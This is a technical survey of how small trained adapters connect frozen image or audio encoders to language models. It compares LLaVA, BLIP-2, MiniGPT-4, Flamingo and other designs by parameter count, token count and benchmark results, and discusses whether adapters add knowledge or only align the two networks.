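# What an adapter adds when a frozen vision or audio encoder is joined to a language model, and what errors remain

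## The question and the parts of the system

A multimodal language model takes a picture or a sound together with text, and answers in text. Many of these systems combine two existing neural networks. One is an encoder, which turns an image or a sound into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). The other is a language model, which continues text. Neither can use the other's output directly, so engineers put a third, much smaller network between them, called an adapter (also called a connector or projector). In the version of this recipe that takes the least compute, engineers train only the adapter.

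In this report, a neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers in small steps to bring the network's output closer to a set of examples. A pretrained network has already been trained on other data.

A few hours of adapter training can turn a text-only language model into a system that describes photographs. The adapter may only convert the encoder's output into a form the language model can use, or it may also learn something about the world that neither the encoder nor the language model had learned. The difference affects how to fix errors. If the adapter only converts, a wrong answer probably comes from the encoder or the language model, and more adapter training would mostly be wasted. If the adapter can learn more than that, training it on a thousand well-chosen examples might be enough to fix the error.

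The design goes back to *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021), which trained an image encoder to feed a language model whose weights stayed fixed. Merullo and colleagues then froze the image encoder as well and trained only a linear map between the two. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) treats that step as the start of the "adapter style". *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, the best-known descendant. Most current vision-language models train the encoder and language model together, as *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) notes. The older design is still the clearest case for studying what an adapter adds and what errors remain, because training changes only one small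 module.

### One photograph, step by step

A user might show the system a photograph of the Petřín Lookout Tower and ask, "Which country is this tower in?" The right answer is the Czech Republic. The tower is a steel lattice structure that opened in Prague in 1891, and it closely resembles the Eiffel Tower.

The language model splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table. These vectors are the tokens' embeddings, and the space they lie in is the embedding space. From the sequence of embeddings, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It adds a likely token to the end of the text and repeats the process. The model can do the same computation with any vector of the right length, even one that doesn't correspond to a word, so an image can be given to it as vectors of that length.

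LLaVA encodes the photograph with the image half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The encoder divides the photograph into small square patches and produces one vector per patch. Each vector also draws on the other patches, so the vector for a patch of bare girder can contain some information about the tower around it.

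Write x for the photograph, q for the question and a for the answer. In a notation close to that of Lee and colleagues, the whole system is three lines:

V = E(x)

Z = P(V)

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

E is the encoder, P is the adapter and f is the language model. V is the sequence of encoder vectors, and Z is the sequence of adapter outputs, called visual tokens. The question's embeddings are emb(q), and the semicolon joins two sequences in order. The language model thus assigns a probability to an answer given the visual tokens followed by the words of the question.

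The sizes are easiest to follow in LLaVA-1.5, the version that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. It takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, which makes a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 patches. If the question about the tower comes to eight tokens, and leaving aside the fixed phrases that LLaVA puts around every question, the shapes are these:

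| Stage | Shape |
|---|---|
| Encoder output V | 576 vectors of width 1,024 |
| Visual tokens Z | 576 vectors of width 4,096 |
| Embedded question | 8 vectors of width 4,096 |
| Input to the language model | 584 vectors of width 4,096 |

The adapter here is a projection layer, the simplest kind, which treats each patch vector v separately. Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, write it as W₂ φ(W₁v + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ turns the vector's 1,024 numbers into 4,096, the nonlinear function φ changes each number so that the two matrices don't reduce to one, and W₂ combines the results into 4,096 new numbers. The two matrices hold 1,024 × 4,096 + 4,096 × 4,096 = 20,971,520 weights, and the offsets b₁ and b₂ add 8,192 more, for a total of about 21 million parameters. The encoder has about 0.3 billion, according to *Imp* (2024), a paper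 on small multimodal models for phones, and the language model has about 7 billion. The adapter, which is the trained part, therefore holds roughly 0.3 percent of the system's parameters.

Two limits follow from the formulas. P receives only V, so two photographs with identical encoder output would get identical visual tokens, however long the adapter was trained. This adapter also handles one patch at a time, so the encoder or the language model has to compare the top of the tower with its base.

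Visual tokens are a kind of soft prompt, which is a set of input vectors that match no word but steer a language model as a typed prompt does. Neo and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that adapter outputs have no semantic meaning when decoded through the vocabulary. This would mean that the patches of the tower do not arrive as something near the embedding of "tower", though the extent to which adapter outputs lack word meanings is now disputed. Earlier soft prompts were fixed, with one set of vectors for each task, such as summarising. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues describe their method as a soft prompt whose vectors change from image to image.

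### Training one part through another

Training needs examples with known answers. For LLaVA's adapter these are pictures with captions, and the "question" is a request to describe the picture briefly. The quantity to push down, the loss, is the cross-entropy of the answer:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | xᵢ, qᵢ)

Here θ stands for the adapter's parameters and N for the number of examples. An answer of several tokens contributes one term for each token, based on its probability given the tokens before it. If the system gives the token "Czech" a probability of 0.02, that term is −ln 0.02, about 3.9. At a probability of 0.60, it is about 0.5. The question and the visual tokens contribute no terms. Training therefore sets no target for the visual token for a patch of girder, and the adapter can produce any vector that makes the right answer more probable.

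To lower the loss, the training program needs its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. The chain rule of calculus splits it in two:

∂L/∂θ = Σₖ (∂L/∂zₖ)(∂zₖ/∂θ)

where zₖ is the k-th of the 576 visual tokens. The factor ∂L/∂zₖ gives the effect on the loss of a small change in that visual token. Getting it means working backwards from the answer through every layer of the language model, of which LLaVA-1.5's 7-billion-parameter version has 32, according to *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026). The language model's weights enter this calculation as constants. The factor ∂zₖ/∂θ concerns the adapter alone. The program then subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from θ and leaves every other weight as it was.

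A frozen model is not changed during the training in question, but it is still used at every step. The adapter learns from how the frozen language model responds to its output.

The loss rewards anything that makes the answer more probable, so an adapter can also learn to affect the language model in ways unrelated to vision. Lee and colleagues trained adapters on answers that came without written reasoning. Their smallest language model, Qwen3 4B, then wrote out reasoning in only 19 percent of its responses on one benchmark, even though its reasoning mode was on and its weights had not changed. The visual tokens were acting as an instruction to answer immediately.

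"Frozen" describes a stage of training rather than a model. LLaVA's language model is frozen only in stage one, when the adapter is trained on about 595,000 image-caption pairs. In stage two, Liu and colleagues trained the adapter and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. LLaVA-1.5 follows the same plan, with about 6 hours for stage one and 20 for stage two on eight GPUs. Its published benchmark scores therefore come from a language model that has trained on pictures, so they are weak evidence of what an adapter does alone. Better evidence comes from systems in which only the adapter is ever trained. Lee and colleagues trained an adapter of 50 million parameters for GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters for nine pairings of three encoders with three language models.

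### What "adding knowledge" can mean

Suppose the system looks at the Petřín photograph and answers "France". Something is missing, but "knowledge" is too loose a word to say what.

The system may lack a stored fact, meaning a statement about the world that a model can produce from its weights. For example, the language model may have no record that the Petřín tower is in the Czech Republic. This is easy to check by typing the tower's name and asking which country it is in, without any picture. An adapter could in principle supply the fact by learning to turn the image patches of this one tower into vectors that push the language model towards "Czech". But the adapter takes no part when the input is text alone, so the system could give the answer for the photograph and still fail on the typed name.

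A perceptual distinction is a difference between inputs that a model can tell apart. For example, the Petřín Tower in Prague has an octagonal cross-section, while the Eiffel Tower has a square one. It is also about a fifth as tall, though a photograph may not show this. If the encoder gives both towers nearly the same vectors, the rest of the system has no basis for telling them apart. Researchers usually check for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the encoder's vectors to separate the two towers. If the probe succeeds, the distinction was already in the vectors before the adapter was added.

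The system may also lack access, the ability to use a fact or a distinction when a given input calls for it. In this example, the language model gives the right country for the tower's typed name, and the probe separates the towers using the encoder's output, but the combined system still answers "France" when shown the photograph. An adapter must at least supply access, and the open question is whether it ever supplies more.

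Tsimpoukelli and colleagues give an early example of a system using a picture to reach a language model's knowledge. Shown an aeroplane and asked who invented it, their system could answer with the Wright brothers. The training captions had general words like "person" in place of proper names, so the name must have come from the language model's training on text. The example was hand-picked, and samples like it took about five tries. On OKVQA, a set of picture questions that call for outside knowledge, the system got only 5.9 percent right with no worked examples in the prompt. The same method got 4.0 percent with a much smaller language model, and a version trained on blacked-out pictures got 3.3 percent. They also trained the whole image encoder, so the result shows that a frozen language model's facts can be reached from a picture, but not whether a small adapter is enough to do it.

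### Guesses and hallucinations

The question itself makes "France" a likely mistake. Someone who heard "Which country is this tower in?" without seeing the photograph might well say France too. A language model's most likely answer given the text alone is called its language prior. If the photograph had shown the Eiffel Tower, that answer would have been marked correct even if the model had not used the image.

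A blind control gives the same model the same question with the image removed. Lee and colleagues ran one on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with images from many academic subjects. GLM-5.2 with its adapter scored 56.8 percent with the images and 42.3 percent without them, where random guessing gives 12.2 percent. The model can therefore get most of its score without the images, which add 14.5 points. On the related benchmark MMMU, the gain depends on the subject. In accounting, where the image contains figures that the question leaves out, adding the image raised the score from 36.7 to 56.7 percent. In art, the score fell from 63.3 to 56.7 percent, but with 805 questions across about 30 subjects, that drop amounts to about two questions.

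A stricter test is to train a second system on blacked-out images from the start, as Tsimpoukelli and colleagues did. This amounts to training a fixed soft prompt, which can learn the form of a good answer but nothing about any picture. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, this system scored 26.2 percent, against 29.5 percent for the one that could use the images. Removing the picture only at test time would not have shown how much of the performance came from the fixed prompt.

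A hallucination is output that states something the image or sound does not support. Liu and colleagues showed LLaVA a picture of a refrigerator containing yogurt and strawberries and asked whether it contained strawberry-flavoured yogurt. LLaVA answered yes, although the picture showed the two foods only separately. Calling the tower in the Prague photograph the Eiffel Tower is also a hallucination. If the system correctly names the Petřín tower but places it in Slovakia, that is better described as an ordinary factual error, because the language model might make the same mistake if given the name as text. Benchmarks do not always distinguish the two kinds of error, and many measure hallucination only by asking about objects that are absent from the picture.

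### Three views of the adapter

Researchers disagree about what adapter training contributes, but more than one of them can be right about the same system because "knowledge" has several senses.

One view is that the adapter only aligns the encoder with the language model, meaning it makes the encoder's output usable by the language model. Gröger and colleagues defend this view with the finding that 10 to 20 percent of the usual caption data is enough to get most of the benefit.

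The adapter may also learn something of its own, such as a visual skill that the system lacked. When Lee and colleagues trained only the adapter on 1,000 examples of matching points between two pictures, accuracy on a separate benchmark for that skill rose from 26.2 to 56.4 percent.

The remaining view is that the language model itself turns raw visual tokens into recognisable concepts as they pass through its layers. Neo and colleagues found that the vectors at the image positions in LLaVA-1.5 come to resemble words for what the patches show, although nobody had trained the language model to produce words at those positions.

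## Adapter designs, from LLaVA's projection to query transformers

The smallest adapters are a single matrix with a few million weights, and the largest add ten billion parameters, more than LLaVA-1.5's 7-billion-parameter language model. Adapters also differ in how many vectors they produce per image, from 32 to more than a thousand. These choices limit what an adapter can learn and how much of the image it can pass to the language model.

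### Projection layers

The first LLaVA has about the simplest adapter possible. Liu and colleagues multiply each encoder vector v by one matrix W to get a visual token Wv. With encoder vectors of width 1,024 and a language model of width 4,096, W has 1,024 × 4,096 = 4,194,304 weights. The encoder splits a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, so the language model gets 256 visual tokens per image.

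LLaVA's projection is a single matrix, so each of a visual token's 4,096 numbers is a weighted sum of the same 1,024 inputs. If the encoder represents "metal lattice" by one direction in its vector space and "sky" by another, the matrix can map each to a direction the language model responds to. But a linear map can't produce a signal that appears only when two features occur together, because its output for the pair is the sum of its outputs for each. The two-layer perceptron in LLaVA-1.5 can produce such a signal because it has a nonlinear function between its two matrices. It has five times as many parameters as the single matrix.

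*MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also trained a single linear layer, but put it after a frozen query transformer from an earlier system, BLIP-2. The layer therefore receives 32 vectors of width 768 per image instead of a grid of patches. It needs about 3.1 million weights for a language model of width 4,096.

### Merging neighbouring patches

Giving every patch its own token requires a lot of computation for large images. LLaVA-1.5-HD, a variant that Liu and colleagues built for higher resolutions, cuts an image into tiles of 224 by 224 pixels, encodes them separately and adds a shrunken copy of the whole image. The largest format has six tiles, which together with the copy produce 7 × 256 = 1,792 visual tokens if none of the image is padding. The language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation for these comparisons grows with the square of the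 number of tokens.

Patch merging cuts the number of tokens to a quarter. The adapter takes each two-by-two block of neighbouring patches, joins their four vectors end to end and passes the result through a two-layer perceptron. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL models work this way and turn 576 encoder vectors into 144 visual tokens. The InternVL models use a similar step called pixel unshuffle.

Merging doesn't have to lose information. With LLaVA-1.5's widths, four vectors of 1,024 numbers become one of 4,096, so the 144 visual tokens hold as many numbers as the encoder's 576 output vectors (144 × 4,096 = 576 × 1,024 = 589,824). The perceptron has about 34 million weights if its middle layer is also 4,096 wide. It can compare a patch with three of its neighbours, but not with a patch on the other side of the picture.

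### Query transformers

A query transformer compresses the image much further. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *BLIP-2*, introduced the best-known one, the Q-Former. It starts from 32 query vectors of width 768, which are trained parameters and the same for every picture. These collect information from the encoder vectors v₁, …, v_N through an operation called cross-attention. In simplified form, for query qᵢ:

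aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · Kvⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · Kvₘ / √d)

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ Uvⱼ

K and U are trained matrices, and d is the number of entries in the query vector. The product qᵢ · Kvⱼ measures how well patch j matches query i. The exponentials turn these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output oᵢ is the weighted average of the patches. If a query puts almost all its weight on four patches at the top of a tower, its output mostly describes the top of the tower. The queries' roles emerge in training.

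The Q-Former applies cross-attention in every second block, and its queries exchange information with one another in every block. Li and colleagues initialized it with the weights of BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. It has 188 million parameters. With a CLIP encoder, it takes in 257 vectors of width 1,024 (256 patches and one summary vector) and outputs 32 vectors of width 768, which contain less than a tenth as many numbers. A linear layer then converts the 32 vectors to the width of the language model.

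Compressing an image this much means selecting what to keep, and BLIP-2's query transformer does this without the question, which goes only to the language model. If a user asks whether the Petřín tower has eight sides, the 32 vectors must already contain the answer. InstructBLIP, a successor, gives the instruction to the query transformer as well. Idefics2, an open model from Hugging Face, keeps more of the image by using 64 queries for the 576 vectors of a 336-by-336 image.

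Li and colleagues trained the Q-Former in two stages on 129 million images. The first stage lasts 250,000 steps and doesn't use the language model. The Q-Former learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors, to write the caption, and to judge whether a caption belongs to an image. The second stage connects the Q-Former to the frozen language model and trains the Q-Former for another 80,000 steps so that the language model assigns a higher probability to the correct text.

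A Q-Former learns much about how pictures relate to words before it is connected to a large language model. Li and colleagues argue that this earlier stage is necessary because training on text generation through a frozen language model is not enough to link vision and language. LLaVA's first stage uses only that kind of training, and it works for a projection layer, so the extra stage may be necessary for query transformers but not for simpler adapters.

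### Cross-attention inside the language model

Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, took a different route at DeepMind, a year before BLIP-2 and LLaVA. A module much like a query transformer, the Perceiver Resampler, reduces each image or video to 64 vectors. These never enter the language model's input. Instead, Flamingo has new cross-attention layers between the frozen layers of the language model, and the text reads from the image there. If h is the vector at some text position and Z is the set of 64 visual vectors, a new layer computes:

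h′ = h + tanh(α) · A(h, Z)

A is cross-attention with queries from the text. The gate α is a single trained number per layer that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the system at first computes exactly what the original language model would, and visual information enters only as training moves α away from zero. The information a word receives from the image can depend on the question, although the resampler has already reduced the image to 64 vectors without using any text. Each stretch of text attends directly only to the image just before it, so a prompt can contain many images.

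Li and colleagues count 1.4, 1.8 and 10.2 billion trainable parameters in the three Flamingo models, the largest of which builds on a frozen language model of 70 billion. Alayrac and colleagues trained them on text and images from about 43 million web pages, more than 2 billion image-text pairs and 27 million short videos. The language model's original weights stay the same, but billions of new ones, trained partly on web text, change the vectors as they pass through the network, so freezing constrains the model less than it does with a projection layer. The new weights could store facts, so a correct answer from Flamingo doesn't show that the fact came from the frozen language model.

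| System | Adapter | Trained parameters | Visual tokens per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | One matrix | 4.2 million | 256 |
| MiniGPT-4 | One linear layer after a frozen Q-Former | 3.1 million | 32 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Two-layer perceptron | 21 million | 576 |
| Patch merging at LLaVA-1.5's widths | Two-layer perceptron on blocks of four patches | 34 million | 144 |
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 188 million | 32 |
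| Flamingo, largest | Resampler and gated cross-attention | 10.2 billion | 64, read inside the language model |

The counts for LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 assume a language model of width 4,096 and cover only the adapter.

### LLaVA's recipe and a common mistake about it

LLaVA's first stage trains only the matrix W, in a single pass over the captioned images. With only this adapter trained, the system can already answer simple questions. The evidence here is one example, in which it told Liu and colleagues that a man in a photograph was wearing a yellow shirt, and answered "Yellow" when they asked for a single word or phrase.

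For the second stage, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoned answers from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images. Training then updates W and all of the language model's weights over three passes through this data, while the image encoder stays frozen.

The original LLaVA paper lists all of the language model's weights as trainable in stage two, and the LLaVA-1.5 paper repeats that LLaVA "optimizes the whole LLM". Descriptions of LLaVA often get this wrong. For example, *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, describes most of the language model as frozen, with only a subset of its parameters changing in later stages.

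LLaVA's language model therefore does not stay frozen, and a high score might come from the language model having learned to read visual tokens or the patterns in a particular benchmark's questions and answers. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about the contents of photographs, rose from 51.4 to 62.0 percent when Liu and colleagues added GQA's training questions to the second stage of training without changing the adapter's design.

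The second stage raised LLaVA's score from 21.5 to 85.1 on 90 questions about 30 photographs, with GPT-4 as the judge. A score of 100 would match a text-only GPT-4 working from correct descriptions of the pictures. Training the language model may not explain the whole gap, because the second stage also replaced short captions with conversations and long answers. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), a survey co-written by one of LLaVA's developers, reports that training only the projection on the conversational data was enough for LLaVA's chat demo, although it took longer. A demo is a loose test, but this suggests that much of the gap comes from the data.

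Skipping the first stage of training also lowered LLaVA's accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 90.9 to 85.8 percent. The drop understates what the adapter does, since many of the questions don't need a picture and a text-only GPT-4 got 82.7 percent.

### MiniGPT-4's small second stage

Both stages of MiniGPT-4's training update only the linear layer. The first stage covers about 5 million image-text pairs in 20,000 steps, which took about ten hours on four GPUs. Zhu and colleagues found that after this stage the model's output showed a lot of knowledge about pictures but was often badly written, with repetition, unfinished sentences or irrelevant text.

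The repair began with the model itself describing 5,000 images at length. ChatGPT, which couldn't see the images, removed repetitions and completed broken sentences. People then checked the descriptions and kept about 3,500. Training on these took 400 steps, or about seven minutes on one GPU. On 100 test images, the share of failed outputs fell from 35 to 2 percent for detailed descriptions and from 32 to 1 percent for poems.

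Most of the text came from the model's own first attempts, so this stage can't have taught it much about what things look like. It mainly changed how the language model wrote, even though that model's weights stayed frozen. Lee and colleagues saw the same kind of influence when their visual tokens suppressed written reasoning, but here it was useful. Adapter-only training can also do harm this way, as in InstructBLIP, which trains only its query transformer on instructions. When a user asked it to explain in detail whether a picture was unusual, it answered "yes". Liu and colleagues blame this partly on the frozen language model, which left the adapter to control the length of the answer.

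MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 use the same encoder and Q-Former, but MiniGPT-4 connects them to Vicuna, a chat model, and BLIP-2 to Flan-T5. Zhu and colleagues tested both on explaining memes, writing recipes, drafting advertisements and composing poems for 100 images. Human judges accepted 65 of MiniGPT-4's answers and 5 of BLIP-2's. Fine-tuning BLIP-2 on the 3,500 image descriptions used for MiniGPT-4 didn't close the gap, and its answers stayed short. The language model is the most likely source of these abilities. BLIP-2 still did better on ordinary visual questions, scoring 42.4 percent on GQA against MiniGPT-4's 32.2, so performance on the writing tasks is a poor measure of how well a system recognizes what is in an image.

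### How much the design matters

Comparing finished systems reveals little about their adapters, because the systems also differ in other ways. BLIP-2 beat the largest Flamingo on VQAv2, 65.0 to 56.3 percent, with 1/54 as many trainable parameters. On OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge, Flamingo scored higher, 50.6 to 45.9 percent. Li and colleagues suspect this is because Flamingo's language model is larger and contains more knowledge.

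Liu and colleagues changed one thing at a time between LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5. Replacing LLaVA's projection matrix with a two-layer perceptron raised GQA accuracy from 46.8 to 47.3 percent and the score on MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions with a maximum of 2,000, from 1,324 to 1,355. Adding VQAv2 questions to the training data had already raised the MME score from 810 to 1,197. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the same replacement while adapting their image encoder to a language model and found a similarly small gain, from 77.2 to 78.1 on average. In both cases other parts of the system were also learning and could have made up for a weaker adapter.

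MiniGPT-4's variants don't have that problem, except for one that also trains the Q-Former. All had the same training data:

| Variant | A-OKVQA (%) | GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One linear layer after the frozen Q-Former | 58.2 | 32.2 |
| One linear layer, no Q-Former | 56.9 | 33.4 |
| Three linear layers after the frozen Q-Former | 49.7 | 31.0 |
| One linear layer, Q-Former also trained | 52.1 | 28.0 |

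Removing the Q-Former made almost no difference, even though it had been trained on 129 million images. Adding trainable parameters made the system worse. Zhu and colleagues conclude that one layer is enough for the amount of data they had, so a larger adapter might still perform better with more data.

A comparison from November 2026 gives a less reassuring picture. *SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) connected the same frozen encoder, DINOv2, to the same frozen Vicuna model through a series of adapters, all trained on the same captioned web images. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human ones. COCO-QA contains questions about objects, numbers, colours and places. POPE contains yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, so guessing gets about half of them right.

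| Adapter | Visual tokens | CIDEr | COCO-QA (%) | POPE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 576 | 0.286 | 21.3 | 61.7 |
| Two-layer perceptron | 576 | 0.469 | 33.5 | 66.8 |
| Patch merging | 144 | 0.511 | 34.1 | 57.2 |
| Convolutional | 144 | 0.230 | 23.9 | 73.9 |
| 32 queries | 32 | 0.263 | 17.7 | 59.3 |
| 64 queries | 64 | 0.194 | 17.2 | 62.0 |
| SAVERA | 576 | 0.562 | 36.1 | 82.9 |

The convolutional adapter combines neighbouring patches with small sliding filters, then averages over areas of the image. SAVERA, the new design, corrects its visual tokens by using the original encoder vectors again, guided by the prompt.

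The table isn't a fair test of design because the token counts differ. Only two pairs of adapters have equal counts, and how their designs compare depends on the benchmark. With 576 tokens each, the perceptron beats the linear layer by 12 points on COCO-QA, while in LLaVA-1.5 its advantage on GQA is half a point. With 144 tokens each, patch merging scores ten points higher than the convolutional adapter on COCO-QA but almost 17 points lower on POPE.

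The training was probably too light for some of the adapters. Doubling the queries from 32 to 64 made captions worse, and lost information is an unlikely cause because the larger set can hold more. These query adapters were also trained on far fewer images than BLIP-2's Q-Former, without a first stage like the one Li and colleagues considered essential. Even SAVERA's captioning score is well below the 0.843 that Flamingo reached in 2022 on the same kind of photographs without training on them. Shen and colleagues also compared their own design with simplified versions of rival designs. Alayrac and colleagues, with far more data, found that their resampler outperformed a perceptron in the same place, the reverse of the order in this table.

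The choice of encoder may explain why the linear layer did so badly here. CLIP and the encoder in MiniGPT-4 learned from images paired with text, so their vectors already reflect distinctions that people put into words. DINOv2 learned from images alone, so its vectors need more conversion before the language model can use them, and a single matrix may not be enough.

None of these experiments holds data, resolution and token count equal across all the designs while giving each one enough training. The evidence is good enough to say that the choice between one projection layer and two matters little, and much less than the training data, when the language model or the encoder is also trained. When only the adapter is trained, the choice can matter a great deal, at least with an encoder that was trained without text. No comparable evidence shows whether query transformers are better or worse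 than projection layers at the same token count.

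## The view that an adapter only aligns

In its strongest form, this view holds that everything in a correct answer comes from one of the two pretrained networks. The encoder supplies the perceptual distinctions, the language model supplies the facts and wording, and the adapter only makes the encoder's output usable by the language model. If so, a single matrix could be enough for the adapter, and training it further would soon stop helping.

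### What no adapter can add

Part of the view follows from mathematics. Let Y be something a user might want to know about a photograph, such as which tower it shows. The mutual information I(Y; V) measures, in bits, how much the encoder's output V reduces uncertainty about Y. Once training has ended and the adapter's weights are fixed, the visual tokens Z depend on the photograph only through V. It follows that

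I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; V)

This is the data-processing inequality, and its proof is short. The information that V and Z give together can be split in two ways:

I(Y; V) + I(Y; Z | V) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; V | Z)

The second term on the left is zero because V determines Z. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(Y; Z) can't exceed I(Y; V).

An adapter can't create a perceptual distinction that the encoder's output lacks. Suppose half of a set of photographs show the Petřín tower and half show the Eiffel Tower, so that identifying the tower in a photograph takes one bit of information. If the encoder gives both towers the same vectors, the vectors carry no information about which tower is shown (I(Y; V) = 0), and the system can only guess, whichever adapter it uses. If the vectors always identify the tower, the adapter can pass on the full bit or lose some of it.

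The inequality leaves room for alignment, because an adapter can make a distinction usable by the language model without adding any information.

Stored facts are a bigger problem for the argument. Let Y now be the country the tower is in. If V identifies the tower, it also determines the country, so I(Y; V) is again one bit, even if neither pretrained network stores where the Petřín tower stands. The adapter could still supply the link to the Czech Republic from its own weights. The inequality limits what Z can convey about the present image but not what the adapter's weights retain from training, so only experiments can show whether adapters store facts in practice.

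### One matrix between two frozen networks

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, used an adapter that could learn very little because it was a single linear map. They trained it on about 3 million captioned web images to connect frozen image encoders to GPT-J, a frozen text-only language model with 6 billion parameters. They chose three encoders that had learned from different amounts of language. CLIP had learned from full captions, NFRN50 from sorting photographs into named classes, such as kinds of animal, and BEIT from filling in hidden parts of images, with no words or labels.

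| Encoder | Captions on COCO (CIDEr) | VQAv2, four worked examples (%) | Animals named correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.549 | 40.34 | 59 |
| NFRN50 | 0.362 | 39.17 | 43 |
| BEIT | 0.223 | 31.72 | 13 |
| NFRN50 with random weights | 0.048 | 37.43 | 0.4 |
| No image | – | 36.99 | – |

Every row used the same language model, the same training captions and a linear adapter. Only the encoder changed, and the system's ability to name things changed with it. BEIT's adapter trained on the same captions as CLIP's but couldn't make up for what BEIT had never learned. In linear probes on the encoders' own vectors, BEIT's generally separated fine categories less well than CLIP's or NFRN50's, so the adapter wasn't simply failing to pass the categories on.

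The best evidence comes from a second version of BEIT that was further trained to classify images. With this encoder, the caption score rose from 0.223 to 0.510, close to CLIP's. The encoder's architecture, the adapter's size, the captions and the language model were unchanged, so the improvement must have come from what BEIT learned in the extra training.

When a caption based on BEIT's vectors named the wrong animal, it usually named a similar one. On a scale of closeness in word meaning, where 1 means the same word, BEIT's wrong animals averaged 0.80, the same as CLIP's. BEIT's vectors seem to carry properties such as "furry" or "lives in water" without distinguishing a squirrel from a rabbit. GPT-J could name a plausible animal from those properties although it had never been trained on images, so it must have learned the link between such properties and animal names from text.

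The question-answering scores are weaker evidence. With four worked examples in the prompt, CLIP beat the blind control by only 3.4 points and an encoder with random weights by 2.9. BEIT scored 5 points below the blind control, so its visual tokens made the answers worse. With no worked examples, CLIP had a clearer lead, scoring 33.3 percent against 20.6 for the blind control. The encoders also gave GPT-J different numbers of visual tokens, from 2 for NFRN50 to 196 for BEIT, which complicates comparisons between encoders but not between the two versions of BEIT.

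Training other parts of the system along with the adapter didn't help much, which suggests that the adapter wasn't holding the system back. Merullo and colleagues trained their own copy of MAGMA, an earlier system that also trains the CLIP encoder and some small layers inside GPT-J. It scored 41.5 percent on the same questions, about a point more than the single matrix, but its captions scored lower, at 0.475 against 0.549.

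Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026), in *Projector Is All You Train*, found something similar with 3D objects represented as clouds of coloured points. Given 16 hours on one GPU, systems that trained only the adapter usually classified objects at least as well as systems that also trained small additions to the language model. Adapter-only training ran about twice as fast, so those systems trained on more examples. When the number of examples was equal, the adapter-only systems did better on one benchmark and worse on the other. The encoder had already been trained to match point clouds with images and text, so this result concerns whether the language model needs training and doesn't show how well an encoder without that earlier training would do.

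Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2023), in *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs*, call their linear maps "translation parameters". One map turns a CLIP vector into a single visual token for a frozen language model, and two others let the system pick an image to match a text. Training took less than a day on one GPU. The system was tested on finding the last picture of a five-picture story among many others. Given only that picture's caption, it ranked the right picture first 11.3 percent of the time, slightly less often than CLIP. Given all five captions and the four earlier pictures, it did so 18.2 percent of the time. CLIP's rate was 8.8 percent with all five captions and fell when the pictures were added. The training data contained only captioned images, sometimes joined in unrelated pairs, and no stories, so the ability to follow a story most likely came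 from the language model's training on text.

### Why a simple map might be enough

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation of why one matrix can connect two networks that never trained together. They propose that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same representation of the world, because pictures and texts are records of the same reality.

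Their argument concerns similarities between vectors. Let f(xᵢ) be a vision model's vector for picture i and g(yᵢ) a language model's vector for its caption. The similarity of two pictures is the product f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ), and the similarity of two captions is g(yᵢ) · g(yⱼ). Huh and colleagues consider an idealized world in which pictures and captions both record events without losing anything. They show that a certain kind of training, which pulls together the vectors of things that occur together, makes both similarities equal to the same quantity, apart from a constant:

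log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

P(i, j) is the probability that events i and j occur close together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. Towers and skylines, for example, occur together more often than they would by chance, in photographs and in writing.

Linear algebra supplies the rest. Subtracting the average vector from each set removes the constant. Two sets of vectors with the same products between all their members can differ only by a rotation or reflection R, so

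g(y) = R f(x) + c

for some fixed offset c. This is a linear adapter. In the idealized world, the vision model and the language model would already have the same map of reality, and training the adapter would only find the angle between the two copies.

Real captions leave things out, and some ideas can't be photographed. Huh and colleagues accept that this limits how far vision and language models can converge. To measure convergence in real models, they took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours according to the vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours according to the language model. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share, so perfect agreement would give 1 and chance about 0.01. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16.

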